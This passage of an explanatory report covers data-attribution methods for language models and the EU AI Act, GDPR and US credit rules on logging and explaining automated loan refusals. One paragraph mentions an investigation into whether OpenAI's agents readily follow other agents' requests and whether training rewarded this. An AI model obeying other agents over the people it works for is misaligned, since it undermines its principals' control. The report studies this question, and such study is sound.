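The last row matters most to anyone hoping that a complete log will explain a language model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues could repeat their run exactly, so missing records didn't cause the poor scores. The sensitivity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% at each of the run's 30,518 steps. That growth compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, more than the computer's number format could hold, and nearly half of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the sensitivity made the scores finite but hardly better than chance. The test of the full run used only 12 subsets for each of two runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the scores were far less accurate than over short stretches.

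The short stretches did need a replay. A simpler method that used one checkpoint scored near zero on the same tests.

### How much the details of the run matter

Methods that follow the training run with less computation can go wrong by ignoring information in the log. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods assumed a simple optimiser, although developers almost always train modern models with AdamW, which is more complicated. They compared the methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving one example out of one training step. When the estimates assumed AdamW instead, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at a typical setting. For the larger Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

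The results for individual examples also apply only to the run they came from. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same pieces of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer who has lost the records of a run therefore can't find out which documents shaped the original model by training a similar one.

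Broader patterns were more stable. The same researchers trained their models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic text, then tested them on problems such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. They continued training from a checkpoint where this skill was just appearing, but left out one kind of text. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when they left out worked examples, and 148 when they left out the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the format as well as the arithmetic. Still, a developer can use experiments like this to learn which kinds of data a skill depends on, without knowing what each document did in the original run.

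MAGIC's other requirements are harder to meet. Each test example takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. That took 15 minutes for the image classifier, but would be prohibitive for a model that took months to train. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to save money by answering 500 questions with 50 replays, but their best method scored only 0.34 on images and 0.39 on text, far below the scores for separate replays. MAGIC also works only if small changes in the weight given to an example have smooth, predictable effects. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so a developer may have to choose a different one before training begins. Otherwise, even perfect records of the run might not be enough.

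### Searching the training data

Searching the training data for a model's words takes far fewer resources. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this, *OLMoTrace*, at the Allen Institute for AI. It takes a passage the model wrote, finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data, and ranks the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens and needs the training data, but not the model's parameters or checkpoints.

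A match shows that a document contains the same words, but not that it caused the model to write them. The model might have written a common phrase without that document, and it might have learned a fact from a page that used different words. Renamed variables cause a similar problem in code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing tool on longer ones, because every new name interrupted the match.

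Some tests of data attribution don't distinguish between texts that state a fact and texts that affected the model's answer. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a language model on short texts and find questions that it answers correctly only afterwards. An attribution method scores well if it retrieves the texts that state the relevant fact. This is a sensible test of a search tool, but another text may have affected the model's answer more, and only retraining could show that.

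The methods need very different records from training.

| Method | Records needed from training |
| --- | --- |
| Text search | Training data |
| Influence functions | Training data |
| TracIn | Training data, several checkpoints and the learning rates |
| MAGIC | Training data in its original order, starting parameters, all settings and random seeds, and software that can repeat the run |

### What the finished model can settle

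An obvious reply to Saphra is that a model's past can't change what it computes now. If somebody copied every parameter of a trained network into a new one, the copy would give the same outputs without having been trained. To test whether a neuron helps the network recognise bees, a researcher can disable that neuron in the finished network and see whether the network still recognises them. Saphra accepts part of this, saying that researchers can establish simple claims from a finished model alone, for example that a neuron responds to a certain property or that the model still holds a certain kind of information.

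She also thinks these experiments are less reliable than they look, since disabling a neuron puts the network in a state it may never have been in before. This worry is fair, because in GPT-2, for instance, backup components can hide the importance of the ones a researcher disables. Checkpoints can then give her extra evidence for choosing between two interpretations of the finished model. But explaining the model doesn't require them, since better experiments on it could settle the same question.

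Saphra is right about claims of origin and purpose. "This neuron is for recognising bees" can mean that the network uses it to recognise bees, which researchers can check by examining the finished model. It can also mean that training produced the neuron because it helped with bees, which requires evidence from training. Biderman and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model computes from why those computations developed. They consider the second question more scientific, and think that explaining why a model gave a particular output is useful mostly for purposes such as compliance and product assurance. The refused applicant wants that kind of explanation, and the bank can give it to her without training records.

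Answering METR's question about OpenAI's agents does require information about training. Experiments on a copy of the model could show how readily it follows other agents' requests, but not whether training had rewarded it for doing so. To find that out, investigators would need to know which tasks and rewards OpenAI had used. Ideally, they would also have checkpoints from before and after that training, to see when the behaviour appeared. If OpenAI hadn't saved those checkpoints, it could recreate them only by repeating the training run exactly.

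## What does the law require to be logged and explained?

Which records an organisation saves depends partly on the law. For the refused loan, the two most relevant European Union laws are the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Since the 1970s, credit law in the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusals.

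The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that uses a scoring model it built is both. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the Act's definition of an AI system, but we assume here that the bank's scoring service meets that definition.

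| Article | Duty | Owed by | Owed to | Start date for credit scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Provider | Authorities that enforce the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | The same authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer | The same authorities | 2 December 2027 |
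| 18 | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | Provider | The same authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | Investigate serious incidents | Provider | The same authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain individual decisions | Deployer | The person affected | 2 August 2026 |

All six duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first four because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

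### What a log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: noticing when the system might become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people from a crowd by their faces. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

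Mahale correctly concludes that the text of the Act sets no minimum for what credit-scoring systems must log. The twelve records he proposes go much further than the Act. The bank could arguably serve all three purposes by logging software errors, model versions and monthly accuracy, without saving the four inputs behind any particular refusal.

The Act leaves the detail of what to log to a technical standard, but the Commission's request for that standard refers back to the Act. In just 32 words, the Commission asks the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. The standard's contents matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

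### The draft logging standard

The standards bodies have since written a draft, prEN 18229-1, published by CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. An online standards shop lists the draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, as released for comment on 28 May 2026 and planned for publication on 30 May 2027. That would give companies about six months before the logging duty begins. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that a companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft but was not finished either.

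The German standards body DIN sells the draft's English text from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and the opening pages are free to read online. Mahale therefore goes too far in writing that drafts at this stage are not public, so nobody reading the public record can know what this one requires.

Those pages suggest that the standard is meant to help verify how a system was functioning rather than explain its decisions. They define traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from its logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank, for instance, would have to show that the approved version of its model was running and that it was scoring loan applications, not job applications.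 This would help explain the refusal by identifying the right version of the model, but the bank could show all of it without knowing why the applicant scored 0.41.

Under the draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and hazards. Its examples of events are changes in inputs, accuracy, use of computing resources and security. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could matter a great deal for later complaints, since it might take much longer than six months. It is unclear whether a refused loan would count as irreversible harm.

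The draft may change before publication. The final version will be voluntary, and following it will not create a presumption of compliance until the EU publishes a reference to it.

### Six months of logs and ten years of documents

The refused applicant complained six months after the decision. If the bank keeps logs only for the minimum period, it may have deleted hers by then. It would still have the technical documentation, which describes how the model was designed, trained and tested. But that documentation does not contain her four inputs, and the bank cannot run the old model from a description of it.

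Mahale points out that the log can expire twenty times sooner than the documentation, though this ratio is slightly misleading because the two periods start at different times. The ten years for documentation run from the day the system went on the market or into service, so if a loan is refused nine years later, the provider has to keep the documentation for only one more year. The six months for logs is a minimum, and other laws may require more. Banks, for example, keep these logs under the record-keeping rules for financial services, though Mahale notes that those rules weren't designed for working out which part of a system caused a decision.

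The duty to keep logs also covers only those under the provider's or deployer's control. Suppose the bank's loan agent runs on another company's language model and fetches credit files from an outside agency. The bank might keep the finished letter, while the AI company keeps the prompts and the agency keeps a record of what it sent. All three could comply with the Act without anyone having the complete trace.

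### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of the six duties that the applicant can invoke herself. It covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer's decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

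The bank would at least have to tell her that a model scored her application and that the bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.50. It is less clear whether it must also tell her about her young accounts. Mahale thinks the right in Article 86 doesn't cover how the system produced its output. That reading is less natural here than when a loan officer weighs the score along with other evidence, because this bank refuses automatically and its decision depends on little except the score and whatever lowered it. A court may have to decide. On either reading, Article 86 gives her no access to the log or the model, so she couldn't check the explanation.

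Mahale argues that the right to an explanation is already in force but the logging duty is not, so for 16 months people could demand explanations from organisations that the Act does not yet require to keep any logs. His dates are correct. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision, also gives 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, and the European Union did not postpone that part of the Act.

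However, he doesn't discuss Article 111(2), which the same amendment rewrote. It covers high-risk systems that were put on the market or into service before the postponed duties start (2 December 2027 for credit scoring). The Act applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. The ban on certain AI practices applies regardless, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

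Every credit model in use today went into service before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore means that the applicant has no right under Article 86 now, and will get one only if the bank significantly changes the model's design after that date. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer loans would count as such a change. A second difficulty is that the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is one of the postponed provisions.

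A court might also read the law the opposite way. The amendment's preamble describes Article 111(2) as a grace period for systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply. If that phrase means only the postponed provisions, Article 86 already binds the bank. The dates do leave the gap that Mahale describes, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right in the meantime.

### Investigations and inspections

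Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring someone to find out why a system failed. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The uncertainty about older systems also applies here.

One mistyped debt ratio would almost certainly not be a serious incident, but thousands of discriminatory refusals might be, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to leave the model untouched only preserves evidence that already exists, so it can't recover applicants' inputs that the bank never saved.

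Authorities have more power to check an explanation than the applicant does. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, they get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used for training and testing. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. From December 2027, they can also request the logs, although for credit scoring the provider will largely have decided what the logs contain.

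The AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI, can also order a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, except systems provided by regulated financial institutions. If an AI company sold the bank a loan agent based on the company's own language model, the AI Office could order the company to keep the agent's traces, but it couldn't use this power on the bank's own scoring model.

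The amended Act also makes it easier to test for discrimination, which can require sensitive data such as applicants' race. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting the data protects applicants' privacy but may prevent later investigators from repeating the test.

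### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR gives the applicant a clearer claim today. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate.

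The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

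The bank could therefore satisfy the Court by telling the applicant that a debt ratio of 0.30 would have raised her score to 0.50, but not by giving her a log of every multiplication. The explanation must cover what was "actually applied", so a bank that has since retrained its model must still explain the old one. The GDPR doesn't list the records needed for this, but a bank without them may be unable to give the required explanation.

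The applicant can check part of the explanation herself. She has a right to a copy of her personal data, so she may notice that a clerk typed 0.40 instead of 0.25. She can also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. If the bank says the rest is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. An independent person could therefore examine the method even if the applicant never does.

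The main limitation is that this right covers only decisions made entirely by software. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank whose loan officers genuinely reconsider each case could still argue that the right doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act could cover those cases because it doesn't require the decision to be made entirely by software. It is meant to fill such gaps, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

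The GDPR also limits how long the bank can keep its evidence. Organisations may store data about identifiable people only for as long as their purpose requires, but the law sets no standard period. The bank could probably justify keeping four inputs and a score for as long as the applicant can challenge the refusal. Keeping an agent's full trace, payslips included, for ten years would be harder to justify. Mahale proposes keeping traces as long as the documentation, which would mean ten years, and acknowledges that he hasn't analysed the conflict with the GDPR. Keeping the old scoring model is much less of a problem, because its four weights and constant contain no information about any particular customer.

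### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives borrowers an older and more specific right. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and these must be the ones the lender actually relied on, even if others would sound plausible. Telling the applicant only that her score was too low isn't enough.

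In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said that lenders using complicated algorithms must still give specific reasons. The bureau can withdraw guidance like this, but only Congress can remove the right to reasons, because it is part of the statute.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months after notifying her. If an American applicant complained after six months, the lender would still have to have these records, and a regulator should be able to find a mistyped debt ratio in them. But without a copy of the old model, the regulator might not be able to tell whether young accounts really lowered her score the most.

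Even when the model is available, the principal reasons for a decision can depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing these reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the cutoff.

As before, her accounts are 2 years old on average and her debt ratio is 0.40. The raw score still rises by 0.182 for each year of account age and falls by 0.0364 for each 0.01 of debt ratio.

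| Compared with | Average account age | Average debt ratio | Points lost on account age | Points lost on debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 6 years | 0.36 | 4 × 0.182 = 0.728 | 4 × 0.0364 = 0.146 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 3 years | 0.32 | 1 × 0.182 = 0.182 | 8 × 0.0364 = 0.291 |

The bank could truthfully put account age first or debt first, depending on the group it chose. The commentary doesn't require the bank to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice might say only "length of credit history". To check that reason, a regulator would need to know which group the bank used and that group's averages.
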